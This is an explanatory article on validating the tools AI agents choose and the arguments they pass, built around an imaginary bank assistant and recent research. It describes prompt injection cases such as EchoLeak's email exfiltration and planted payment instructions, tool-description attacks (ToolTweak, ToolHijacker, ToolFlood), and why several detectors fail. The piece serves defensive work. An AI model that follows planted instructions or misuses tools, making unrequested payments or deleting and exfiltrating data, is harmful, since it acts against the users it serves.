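# Checking the tools that AI agents choose and the arguments they pass

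## What lies between a model's tool call and its effect?

An AI agent consists of a language model, which only produces text, and ordinary software that acts on that text. When a task needs a bank balance, a file or a payment, the model generates a short structured request, known as a tool call, and the software carries it out. A tool is a function the agent may call. Its parameters are the named slots in its interface, and an argument is the value the model puts into a slot.

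A model can choose the wrong tool or pass a wrong or unsafe argument, so two checks belong between the call and its effect. Before the call runs, a selection check tests whether the chosen tool fits the task, the user's authority and the current state. An argument check tests or transforms arguments to keep wrong or unsafe ones from taking effect.

### The path of one call

Take an imaginary bank assistant that customers reach through a chat window. It has four tools.

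| Tool | What it does | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| `get_balance` | reads the balance of an account | `account` |
| `list_payees` | searches the customer's saved payees | `search_text` |
| `transfer` | sends money to a saved payee | `from_account`, `payee_id`, `amount` |
| `export_report` | writes a month's transactions to a file | `account`, `month`, `file_name` |

A customer asks the assistant to pay an electricity bill of $84.50 from a current account. The model does not receive that sentence alone. The orchestrator, which is the software that shows tools to the model, reads its tool calls and runs them, sends the descriptions of all four tools along with it. Each description includes a schema, a machine-readable statement of which parameters the tool takes and what type and range each allows. For `transfer` the model might receive this:

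```json
{
  "name": "transfer",
  "description": "Send money from the customer's account to a saved payee",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from_account": { "type": "string" },
      "payee_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0.01, "maximum": 10000 }
    },
    "required": ["from_account", "payee_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

If an outside program provides the tools, the orchestrator has to fetch these descriptions first. The common standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The orchestrator sends a `tools/list` request to the program, called an MCP server, which returns each tool's name, input schema and usually a description. The server may tailor the list to the credentials on the request, for example by leaving out `transfer` for a customer with read-only access.

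The model now has to find the electricity company. It calls `list_payees` with the search text "electric", and the result contains a payee with the number P-17. Then it writes a second call:

```json
{
  "name": "transfer",
  "arguments": { "from_account": "A-204", "payee_id": "P-17", "amount": 84.50 }
}
```

The exact format of a tool call varies by vendor. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call from a Claude model contains the tool's name, an object holding the input, and an identifier that the orchestrator uses to match the result to the call.

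No money has moved yet, because the call is still only text. The orchestrator parses the call, looks up the function named `transfer`, and runs it with the three arguments, which takes $84.50 out of the account. The orchestrator then passes the function's output, perhaps a confirmation number, back to the model, which either makes another call or writes its answer to the customer.

According to Anthropic, Claude receives only a tool's schema and the returned result, not the developer's implementation. So the model has no information about whether `export_report` pastes the file name into a command line, or whether the bank can reverse a transfer, unless a developer has put that in the description.

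Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* outlines the loop in six steps, and the step in which the model emits a function call comes directly before the one in which the application runs the matching code. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, the application likewise receives a call and then executes code with its input. Neither outline has a separate step for deciding whether the call should run, so the developer has to add one. Under MCP, by contrast, servers must validate all tool inputs and implement access controls, and orchestrators should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and should show the user the inputs before sending them. But the message format doesn't enforce these rules, so a server that skips validation can still exchange valid MCP messages.

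Where a tool runs also determines whose code sits between the call and its effect and can refuse the call. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on the provider's side.

### Four questions about a call

The payment to the electricity company was sound, and saying so means answering yes to four separate questions:

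- Is the call well formed? The tool must exist, the required parameters must be there, and each value must have the type and range that the schema allows.
- Is the tool suitable for this task at this moment?
- Are the values correct and safe, meaning that they match what the user intended and do no harm in the operation that uses them?
- Is this user allowed to do it?

Each of the four faulty calls below fails on one question and passes the other three.

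| The customer's request | The call | Well formed | Suitable tool | Correct, safe values | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the $84.50 electricity bill | `transfer`, A-204 to P-17, 84.50 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same | `transfer`, A-204 to P-17, "84 dollars 50" | **no** | yes | yes | yes |
| "Could I afford to send my landlord $500?" | `transfer`, A-204 to P-09, 500 | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
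| Pay the $84.50 electricity bill | `transfer`, A-204 to P-17, 8450 | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| "What is the balance on my brother's account, A-311?" | `get_balance`, A-311 | yes | yes | yes | **no** |

The amount written out in words is the easy case to catch, because software can compare the call with the schema and refuse it without any information about the customer. Under MCP, a server can report an invalid input as a result with an error flag, and the orchestrator should show that result to the model so that it can correct the call. The model would probably resend the call with the number 84.50.

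The $500 transfer is much harder to catch. The customer only wanted to know whether the account could cover the payment, and `get_balance` would have been enough for that. The call passes a schema check because every field has the right type. It also passes an access check because customers are allowed to pay their own landlords. The amount matches the one the customer mentioned. Catching the mistake requires comparing the call with the customer's request, which the call does not contain.

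In the $8,450 payment, the model left out the decimal point, but the tool and payee are correct and the amount is under the schema's $10,000 limit. A file name can also be dangerous. Suppose the model calls `export_report` with the file name `../../public/march.csv`. This is a string, as the schema requires, but many file systems interpret each `..` as an instruction to go up one folder, so the customer's transactions may be saved somewhere public. Whether a value is safe depends on the operation where it takes effect, which security engineers call the sink.

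In the inquiry about the brother's account, the assistant chooses the right tool, `get_balance`, and the account the customer meant, A-311, but the customer lacks permission to see the balance. Developers can easily allow this failure by accident, because the assistant probably logs in to the bank's systems under its own identity, which can read every customer's balance. If the bank checks only whether the assistant may read A-311, it will allow the call. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad privileges uses them for someone who lacks them. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a nonprofit community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gives the example of an attacker who tricks an agent with database access into running queries the attacker could not run directly. The remedy is to check the permissions of the person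 behind the request. MCP's guidance applies the same principle to identifiers that persist between calls, such as the number of a shopping basket. It says that servers that authenticate their callers should verify the caller's authorization on every call, and not treat knowledge of the identifier as permission.

### How the two checks divide the work

The selection check answers the second of the four questions and the part of the fourth that asks whether this customer may make transfers at all. The argument check answers the first and third. Whether the customer may read account A-311 is also a question of permission, but answering it requires looking at an argument.

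FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, splits permission in much the same way in its AI governance framework. The framework's *Tool Chain Validation and Sanitization* includes a selection check that a tool is "appropriate for the given task, context, and user authorization level". One way to do this is with an allowlist, where the developer lists what each kind of task may use and everything else is refused. For example, an account inquiry may only use read-only tools. A bank assistant with that rule would have refused the $500 transfer if it had correctly recognised the question about the landlord as an inquiry.

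For arguments, FINOS separates the schema, which fixes data types, formats and ranges, from business rules, such as transaction limits and account restrictions. A further test checks whether the parameters make sense in combination. FINOS also calls for cleaning any value that will end up in a database query, a system command or code. Checking arguments therefore usually takes several tests, and writing the schema covers only the first.

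FINOS's *Tool Chain Manipulation and Injection*, part of the same framework, lists five risk factors, two of which are missing or inadequate checks. "Insufficient Tool Selection Validation" means that nothing verifies that the selected tool suits the task and context. "Weak API Parameter Sanitization" means that parameters reach the underlying software without adequate validation. (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.) The other three factors are the order in which agents combine tools, poor isolation between calls, and overly broad access to tools. As an example of a wrong selection, FINOS describes an attacker steering an agent that should check account balances into using payment tools.

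FINOS defines this risk as one caused by "malicious inputs", but the gap is broader. An assistant without a selection check will also run the $500 transfer when no attacker is involved.

### Mistakes and planted instructions

The $500 transfer could have happened in two ways. The model may have misread a hypothetical question as an order. Or the customer may have uploaded a letter from the landlord and asked for a summary, not knowing that someone had hidden an instruction in it for the assistant to send $500 at once.

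The hidden line is an example of prompt injection, which is text planted in what a model reads so that the model follows the planter's instructions. It works because the developer's rules, the customer's message, the uploaded letter and the results of earlier calls all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell instructions from material to work on. OWASP describes this as a lack of separation between data and instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation. In an indirect one, the attacker leaves them in an outside source, such as a web page or an email, for the agent to read. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an indirect case based on EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction. When the recipient later asks Copilot to summarise the thread,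 the assistant instead compiles earlier messages and attachments and sends them out, without the recipient having to click on anything.

A model's mistake and an attacker's instructions can produce exactly the same call. A check that compares the call with the customer's request can therefore stop it without knowing why the model wrote it, which is a good reason to check calls at this point and not rely only on filtering what the model reads. The check has to be stronger against attackers, because they can look for gaps in a rule, while a rule that catches most accidental mistakes is useful even if it has gaps.

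It also affects what should happen after a refusal. Sending the error back to the model helps an agent that hasn't been hijacked to repair its call, but it gives a hijacked agent another try and a hint about what went wrong. FINOS recommends raising the alert level when an agent repeatedly attempts unauthorized tools or invalid parameters. That seems a sensible compromise, because it lets the model correct a simple mistake but treats repeated refusals as a possible sign of hijacking.

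### Where OWASP and CWE place the missing checks

On December 9, 2025, OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, a list of the most critical security risks for agents. Both missing checks fall mainly under the second entry, ASI02, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation". Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, says that agents pick tools "without strong constraints" and that attackers influence either the choice of tool or its arguments. In his example, a tool accepts commands such as "clean old items and provide a summary". A crafted input leads the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them, and the agent then emails the affected data to an outsider with a tool it is authorized to use. In an example from OWASP's threat guide, an attacker manipulates only an argument, changing a booking system's function call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one.

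ASI02 can also include honest mistakes. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* lists ambiguous instructions as a source of tool misuse, along with unsafe combinations of tools and manipulated tool outputs.

Two neighbouring entries cover other parts of the same chain of events. ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack", covers the planted instruction that redirects the agent, and ASI03, "Identity and Privilege Abuse", covers the permissions it acts with. A single bad transfer could belong under all three, and OWASP's publications sometimes classify the same incident differently. For example, an attacker inserted a prompt into the source code of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, instructing it to wipe users' systems. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites this as tool misuse, while the threat guide, which OWASP published the same month,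 lists it under supply chain attacks. The entries are useful as a vocabulary, but counts of incidents per entry would depend heavily on who sorted them.

OWASP also has an older list for language model applications in general, which covers the two problems in separate entries. "Improper Output Handling" is close to a missing argument check. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines it as insufficient validation, sanitization and handling of a model's output before other components receive it. "Excessive Agency" covers agents with more tools, permissions or autonomy than they need, which includes much of what a selection check would limit. Improper output handling ranked fifth and excessive agency sixth in the 2025 edition. In the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, excessive agency is third and improper output handling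 is last. OWASP (2026) tested the experts' ranking for this edition against thousands of real incidents, so some evidence supports excessive agency's rise. Unchecked arguments are still a risk, since improper output handling remains in the top ten.

The American nonprofit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that sorts software flaws by cause. In July 2024 it added *CWE-1426*, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", which applies to a product that uses a generative model and does not sufficiently validate the model's outputs against the product's security, content or privacy policy. This wording is broad enough to cover a wrong tool as well as a bad argument. MITRE notes that with agents the impact depends on what the tools can access. The entry's parent category, "Improper Neutralization", suits arguments better, because it concerns data that a program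 fails to make safe before passing it on, and the mistaken $500 transfer contains nothing to neutralize.

MITRE discourages analysts from using CWE-1426 to label real vulnerabilities because it may still revise the entry and wants them to look first for an older, better understood root cause. If a program feeds model output straight into a component that executes code, the right label is CWE-94 (code injection). MITRE suggests CWE-77 (command injection) for most prompt injection attacks and CWE-116 for output that the program should have encoded or escaped. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists only three vulnerabilities under CWE-1426, but that count doesn't show how common the flaw is because MITRE advises against using the label.

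MITRE prefers the older labels because it sees many reported prompt injection vulnerabilities as looking like ordinary injection flaws in which the dangerous input arrives through the model's output rather than straight from the attacker. It compares them to second-order SQL injection, where a program stores an attacker's text and later puts it into a database query. On that view, a developer should treat an argument from the model exactly like a value that a stranger has typed into a web form, which developers have decades of practice in handling. The choice of a tool has no such close counterpart, because the developer of a web form usually decides in advance which function each button runs.

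## Why does an agent choose the wrong tool?

A model chooses a tool by its description, not its code. It may choose the wrong tool because it misreads a good description, or because the description is vague or deliberately misleading.

### Mistakes that nobody provoked

Agents often choose the wrong tool when two tools are similar. Suppose the bank adds a tool called `export_statement`, which does the same thing as `export_report` but also emails the file to the customer's accountant. If the description leaves out the email, the model has no good way to tell the two apart. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), a study of how many search results to show a model, cites Anthropic's observation that wrong tools and wrong parameters are the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names.

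Details that have nothing to do with a tool's function can also affect whether an agent chooses it. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared two identical tools whose names differed only in a final "1" or "2", and found very different selection rates. In early tests, Qwen 2.5, a small open model, was also much more likely to choose the tool listed first.

Sometimes the list contains no suitable tool. None of the bank assistant's four tools can block a stolen card, for example, so if a customer asks for that, the assistant should say it can't do it. A model that tends to call tools may instead use the closest one available, perhaps transferring the money to a saved payee.

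At other times, the model calls a tool when none is needed. For example, a customer asks what a standing order is, and the model looks up the account balance before explaining. That call does little harm, but a needless call to `transfer` would be harmful.

### How BFCL scores the choice

The usual test of these abilities is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe as a benchmark for function calling in a wide range of real-world settings. Each single-turn item contains a request and one or more tools, which BFCL calls functions. The main groups differ in what they offer the model and what they expect from it:

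| Group | Functions on offer | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | one | one call |
| Multiple | several | one call to the right function |
| Parallel | one | several calls |
| Parallel multiple | several | several calls, each to the right function |
| Irrelevance | only unsuitable ones | no call |

Most of these groups also have a "live" version with requests from real users. The multiple group is the clearest test of choosing between tools, and *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) lists function selection as that group's main challenge. To illustrate irrelevance, youngju.dev (2026), a programmer's blog, describes a user who asks about the meaning of life when the model has tools for weather, product search and flight booking. A harder case is a question about the calories in a Big Mac when the only tool searches for restaurants, because the tool is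 related to the question but can't answer it.

For an item that needs a call, the official scoring compares the function's name and its arguments with the reference answer. A model fails the item if it chooses the wrong tool or passes one wrong argument to the right tool. It passes an irrelevance item only if it makes no call. *bfcl v4*, a documentation page for the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, lists 1,124 irrelevance items among the 5,106 in the current version. A model that never makes a call can't earn a high total, because it fails every item that needs one.

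The overall score alone is a weak measure of tool choice. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a page that tracks benchmark results, agentic tasks such as web search and memory make up 40% of the score and multi-turn conversations 30%. Irrelevance, curated single-turn items and live single-turn items make up 10% each. The highest score on that page in late October 2026 was 77.5. A model could get that score with 95% on the three single-turn parts and 70% on the rest (0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 70 = 77.5), so it doesn't mean that the best model picks a wrong tool almost a quarter of the time.

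### How often current models get it right

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, ran 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models on 309 BFCL items, using the standard format in which the model writes a structured call. Averaged over the models, the accuracy on items that need a single call was as follows:

| | One function on offer | Several functions on offer |
|---|---|---|
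| Curated requests | 86.1% (40 items) | 95.4% (20 items) |
| Requests from real users | 76.6% (25 items) | 73.1% (96 items) |

Most of these models' failures on BFCL's single-call items probably come from something other than the choice of tool. When a model is given only one function, it can't choose the wrong one, so its failures must come from the arguments, missing or extra calls, or the scoring. If wrong choices caused most of the failures, accuracy with several functions (the right-hand column) should be clearly lower. It was higher on the curated requests and only slightly lower on the real ones, though the groups are small and contain different requests.

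Newer models did not score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 86.4% and the later Claude Sonnet 5 got 84.5%, while GPT-4o, from 2024, got 81.9% and GPT-5.6-Sol, from 2026, got 72.2%. The margin of error is about four or five points per model, which is enough to explain the gap between the two Claude models but not GPT-5.6-Sol's lower score. The output format seems to be part of the reason for that score, because GPT-5.6-Sol reached 82.8% on the same items when it wrote its calls as a short Python script instead. Patel and colleagues also warn that some of BFCL's reference answers may be wrong, which matters more as scores approach 100%.

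*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in agents, likewise finds that frontier models consistently choose tools well in a single turn. It finds that they are still weaker in conversations with several turns, tasks where earlier actions change the state of the system, and cases where they should abstain. The 309 items include no irrelevance items, so the figures above don't show how often current models call a tool when they shouldn't call any.

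### What happens when there are more tools

BFCL usually offers only a few functions per request, whereas a company may connect an agent to hundreds. A long list takes a lot of processing, because the model has to read every description before it starts on the request. *The 99% Success Paradox* mentions a setup in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

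Whether a long list of tools also causes wrong choices depends on which tools are in it. Current models seem able to ignore a hundred tools that are clearly unrelated to the request. Patel and colleagues gave the 14 models either only the functions a request needed or 128 functions, with the extra ones drawn from unrelated fields. Average accuracy was 2.3 points lower with 128 functions. Each condition had 31 items, so one item is worth 3.2 points and the average loss was less than one item. Some models improved, such as Claude Sonnet 5, which went from 87.1% to 90.3%.

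Agents find it harder to choose correctly among tools that resemble each other. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) pooled 370 BFCL functions, including near-duplicates such as `calc_area_triangle`, `calculate_triangle_area` and `calculate_area`. For each request, a search program called a retriever ranked the tools by how well their descriptions matched the request and chose a shortlist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to pick exactly one tool from the shortlist. When the right tool was on the list, Claude picked it 87.1% of the time from five tools and 93.1% of the time from lists that averaged 2.2 tools. On requests where the retriever had ranked the right tool second to fifth, the figures were 60.9% and 76.8%.

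These percentages make short lists look better than they are, because they exclude every request whose list lacked the right tool. The short lists contained the right tool for only 62% of the second-to-fifth-ranked requests, and those 62% may have been the easier ones. Over all 120 requests, Claude chose the right tool 73.3% of the time with five tools and 71.7% with the shorter lists. When a one-tool list contained the right tool, Claude could not pick a wrong one, but only 65% of requests had such a list.

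More recent results are also mixed. *TRACER* (2026) tests a method that takes the agent's earlier steps into account when it builds a shortlist of tools. In its main test, four models chose from either all 128 tools or the five that the method selected. Three of the models chose better from the shortlist, with a gain of 4.7 points for GPT-5.4, while the shortlist made almost no difference for Grok-4. On a banking benchmark, however, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did better with the full list than with any version of the method.

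Libraries with thousands of tools cause a clearer decline, at least for small models. *ToolSearcher* (2026) tested how well a model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) found the right tools in libraries of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. It measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the system misses a right tool or adds a wrong one. F1 fell each time the library grew, for every method compared. A basic retriever's score fell from 0.496 with 4,000 tools to 0.415 with 8,000.

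A developer therefore can't judge the risk of a wrong choice from the number of tools alone. Ten overlapping tools may cause more wrong choices than a hundred distinct ones, and a shortlist helps only if the right tool is on it. The next section covers how well shortlists work as a safeguard.

### The model may attend to the right tool and still choose another

A model choosing from a long list might pick the wrong tool because it overlooks the right one. Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, tested this explanation by measuring attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights the parts of its input as it generates each new piece of text. Chen added up the attention on each tool's description just before the model named a tool.

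The main experiment used three open models with roughly 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 300 live BFCL items that offered several tools, and together they chose the wrong tool 198 times out of 900. In 80% of these failures, the correct tool had received more attention than any other, compared with the 21% expected if attention had fallen on the tools at random. The correct tool received less attention than the chosen one in only about 10% of failures.

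Chen then tried to repair the failures in two ways. One was to change the prompt. Moving the correct tool to the top of the list recovered 18% of the failures, listing it twice recovered 17%, and no prompt change recovered more than 23%. Moving the tool also made about as many correct choices wrong as it made wrong choices correct, so overall accuracy stayed at 78%.

The other way was to intervene inside the model, at the stage where it turns what it has read into a choice. These interventions recovered between 59% and 91% of the failures:

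- Raising the score of the correct tool's name in the model's output recovered 59% and broke no correct choices.
- Strengthening the attention to the correct tool's description recovered 91% and broke 2.7% of the correct choices.
- Adding a signal for the correct tool to the model's internal state also recovered 91%, and broke 1.9%.

All three require knowing the right answer in advance, so they help locate the fault but don't provide a remedy. Chen also built a version that works without the answer. When the model is unsure, this version picks whichever of the three leading candidates received the most attention. This raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9% on the BFCL items.

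In a separate test with ten models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, more attention to a tool's description made the model more likely to choose that tool, and less attention made it less likely. This supports the claim that attention influences the choice and is not just correlated with it. But the 80% figure and the repair rates come only from the three smaller models.

Many of Chen's 198 failures would not have occurred in ordinary use. Chen got them by having the models score a fixed set of function names, and the models picked the right function 78.0% of the time this way, compared with 92.9% when they wrote their calls freely. The attention-based selector also lowered accuracy by 27 points in a test with several steps, and correcting the function's name did not correct the arguments. Because the method needs access to a model's internals, nobody outside the companies that run closed models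 can repeat the measurements on them.

Even so, the study casts doubt on the common practice of moving or repeating a tool's description to make it more prominent after a wrong choice. This did little for the models studied because they were already attending to the description.

### When outsiders write the descriptions

Tool descriptions can also be dishonest. In an open catalogue, anyone can publish a tool and write its name and description, which the orchestrator passes to the model. An outsider can therefore influence the model's choice of tool without access to the model, the user or the conversation.

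Sneh and colleagues studied the mildest form of this, in which a legitimate provider wants more business than its competitors. In ToolTweak, the provider can change its tool's name and description but not its parameters, and it has usage statistics and a sample of user requests. A language model rewrites the text for up to ten rounds and keeps the version that attracts the most calls. The researchers used ten tasks, such as weather forecasts and email validation, with five suitable tools for each, so an impartial agent would choose each tool 20% of the time. They also tried adding one fixed piece of promotional text to the description. The table shows how often each model chose the promoted tool:

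| Model | Original text | ToolTweak | Fixed promotional text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

The fixed text beat ToolTweak on five of the six models, so a provider needs hardly any technique. Having a model paraphrase all descriptions in neutral language reduced the effect. ToolTweak's rate on DeepSeek fell from 81.6% to 48.6%, but rose again to 59.7% when the attacker could adapt to the defence. The promoted tools in this experiment were suitable for the task, so users lost little. Other providers lost business, and an attacker could promote a harmful tool in the same way.

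Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) study such an attacker in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*. In their method, ToolHijacker, the attacker controls only the name and description of one malicious tool. The attacker knows what kind of task to target, such as questions about the weather, but not how users will phrase it, and can't query the agent's model or retriever or read the other tools' descriptions. The malicious tool's description has to get the tool onto the retriever's shortlist and then make the model choose it over the others there. The attacker tunes the description on their own copy of the setup, which uses different models, and then publishes it.

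The researchers tested eight models on seven tasks, each phrased in 100 ways. Without the attack, GPT-4o chose an appropriate tool for every request. With a single malicious tool added to MetaTool, a library of 199 genuine tools, it chose that tool 96.43% of the time. In the other library, ToolBench, which has 9,650 genuine tools, the rate was 85.14%. Claude 3 Haiku was the least susceptible of the commercial models, but it chose the malicious tool at least 70% of the time.

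Crude attacks did much worse. A description that simply ordered the model to name the tool succeeded 4% of the time on MetaTool, mostly because the retriever rarely shortlisted it. ToolHijacker's descriptions look like plausible accounts of a useful tool, and this also explains the poor results of the three detectors in the study:

- Known-answer detection gives a model a simple instruction together with the suspicious text and raises an alarm if the model fails to follow the instruction. It missed all the malicious descriptions.
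- Perplexity detection looks for text that a language model finds improbable. It missed all seven malicious descriptions in three of the four tests and six of the seven in the other.
- A variant that measures perplexity in short stretches of text did best, but still missed between four and seven of the seven.

StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to ignore instructions hidden in data, also failed to stop ToolHijacker, which succeeded between 87% and 99.7% of the time. These defences look for commands or teach models to disregard them, but ToolHijacker relies on a description that makes its tool seem like the best one for the job.

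In *ToolFlood*, Jawad and Brunel (2026) attack the shortlist instead. The attacker publishes many tools whose descriptions together match the different ways users phrase a task, so that these tools fill the shortlist and the genuine ones never reach the model. In a ToolBench library of 11,759 tools, an average of 145 fake tools (about 1.2% of the library) filled all five places on the shortlist for 91% of requests.

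This study also tested GPT-5-mini, a somewhat newer model from 2025, which chose an attacker's tool 95.0% of the time, compared with 94.6% for GPT-4o. A more capable model has little room to do better here because the list contains no correct tool. Its only safe option is to call nothing, which BFCL's irrelevance items test. None of the late-2026 frontier models appears in the main results of the three attack papers, so their resistance to persuasive descriptions is an open question. The flooding attack depends much less on the model.

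Jawad and Brunel tried six defences in a smaller attack with 100 fake tools, which succeeded 84.8% of the time against GPT-4o. A filter for prompt injection made no difference, because the fake tools' descriptions contained no instructions. The best defence allowed each publisher at most two places on the shortlist and cut the success rate to 41.4%. An attacker with several accounts could get around this rule, and in many open catalogues a new account is free or costs only as much as a cheap domain name. The attack is much less realistic in a company's own catalogue, where someone reviews each tool before adding it.

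### Putting a statistical bound on the choice

A benchmark's accuracy figure applies only to the tools in that benchmark. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) ask how an agent performs when outsiders keep adding tools, and how certain the answer can be after a limited number of trials.

In a trial of the LLMCert-T method, the software picks a request at random, and a language model writes five misleading tools, which join a pool of 300 genuine ones. A retriever shortlists ten tools and the agent chooses one. The language model then writes five new tools in response to that choice, and the process repeats for ten rounds. The trial counts as a success only if the agent chooses a satisfactory tool in every round.

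The share of successes in 1,000 trials estimates the agent's true success rate, but luck could have pushed it up or down. The researchers therefore calculate an upper bound with the Clopper-Pearson method from 1934. If the true success rate equaled this bound, the probability of getting the observed number of successes or fewer would be exactly 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller.

Suppose an agent fails all 10 trials. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 10 failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. So the agent's true success rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

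With some successes, the calculation adds up the probabilities of every result from zero successes to the observed number. Suppose an agent succeeds in 180 of 1,000 trials. The upper bound is then the p that solves

```
sum over j = 0 to 180 of  C(1000, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(1000 − j)  =  0.05
```

where C(1000, j) is the number of ways to pick j trials out of 1,000. The solution is about 0.201. The observed rate is 18%, and with 95% confidence the true rate is no higher than 20.1%. With 18 successes in only 100 trials, the observed rate would be the same but the bound would be about 25.5%.

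Certification based on an upper bound on success can show that an agent is unreliable, but not that it is safe. Yeon and colleagues tested four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and found them unreliable. With only genuine tools in the pool, the models chose a satisfactory one in at least 69% to 75% of cases. The upper bound on success after ten rounds was about 20% when the added tools were useless but carried labels such as "[official]" or "v2", and also when they were near-copies that crowded the right tool off the shortlist.

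The first of those two figures measures a single choice and the second measures ten correct choices in a row, so they are not directly comparable. An agent that chose correctly 85% of the time in each round, independently of the other rounds, would choose correctly in all ten only 20% of the time. After one round, which is a fairer comparison, the upper bound for the useless tools with impressive labels was 50%, still well below the rate with genuine tools.

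The retriever caused only part of the problem. When the researchers made sure that a satisfactory tool was always on the shortlist, the ten-round bound for the labelled tools rose from 20% to 43%. In one example, the agent chose a fake called "TimeBridge Pro [official]" over a working booking tool in nine rounds out of ten. The bound was 65% in another type of trial, where the added tools requested administrator rights that the user didn't have. Some of these tools' descriptions included a justification for the request, for example that it was necessary for compliance.

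Each bound holds only for the requests, tools and language model used to compute it, and a cleverer attacker could push the true rate lower. Each bound also depends on an automated judge to decide which tools are satisfactory. The judge agreed with human reviewers in 93% of the cases they checked. The method is mainly useful because a developer can rerun it after changing the model, the retriever or a defence to see whether the change helped.

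### Relying on the model's choice alone

An agent usually chooses the right tool when it has a few distinct tools that its own developer wrote. But small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent chooses correctly 99% of the time and each choice is independent, a task with 20 calls has an 18% chance of at least one wrong choice.

Some wrong choices also do more harm than others, but accuracy figures don't measure the difference. A model's BFCL score drops by the same amount whether it confuses two ways of calculating the area of a triangle or makes a payment when the user asked a question. A bank would accept many needless balance checks to avoid one $500 transfer that the customer didn't ask for. So it makes sense to be strictest about the tools that can do the most damage, even if the model rarely picks them by mistake.

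Better models will probably misread fewer tool descriptions, but they can't choose a tool that is missing from the list, and they may be unable to tell from a description that it is false. When tools come from third parties, a second model that reads the same descriptions could accept the same false claims. A check on tool selection needs information that a tool's publisher can't write into the description, such as who published the tool, what permissions the user has, and whether the task requires a payment.

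## How can a system check that the chosen tool fits the task?

A selection check can be written as a short formula. It admits a call to tool `t` with arguments `a` only if three conditions hold:

```
admit(t, a)  =  t is in Allowed(task)
           and  t is in Authority(user)
           and  Pre(t, a, state) is true
```

`Allowed(task)` is the set of tools permitted for this kind of task, and `Authority(user)` is the set this user may use. `Pre` is true if everything that must happen before the call has happened.

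Suppose the bank sorts requests into inquiries, which may use only `get_balance` and `list_payees`, and payments, which may also use `transfer`. Suppose also that `transfer` has one precondition, which is that the customer has confirmed the payee in the bank's app. The check then handles three calls as follows:

| The customer's request | The call | Task allows the tool | Customer has authority | Preconditions hold | Result |
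|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Could I afford to send my landlord $500?" | `get_balance`, A-204 | yes | yes | yes (none needed) | run |
| Pay the $84.50 electricity bill (customer has confirmed P-17) | `transfer` to P-17 | yes | yes | yes | run |
| Pay the plumber $120 (two plumbers are saved, and the model picked one) | `transfer` to P-22 | yes | yes | **no** | refuse |

In the last row, `transfer` is the right tool for the task and the customer may use it, but the call comes too early. The assistant should ask which plumber the customer means, and the same call may then pass. The mistaken $500 transfer to the landlord would fail two checks, because `transfer` is not allowed for an inquiry and the customer has not confirmed a payee. The $8,450 payment for an $84.50 bill would pass, because this precondition covers the payee but not the amount.

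The formula is easy to evaluate, but `Allowed(task)` is hard to fill in because a person or a system has to decide what the task is and which tools it needs.

### Offering only the tools a task needs

The simplest approach is to hide the tools that a task doesn't need. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a version called the tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside data, a model picks the tools that the user's request needs from the full list, and software removes the others. For example, if the user wants a summary of their emails, the agent keeps the tool that reads email and loses the one that sends it.

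AgentDojo introduces a benchmark of the same name for such defences, and most later studies use it. The benchmark simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. One banking task is to pay the bill in a file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 629 test cases.

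In each case, the benchmark plants the attacker's instructions in data that the agent has to read for its task, such as the file with the bill. The agent's calls change the simulated accounts and inboxes, and ordinary code inspects the result at the end. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

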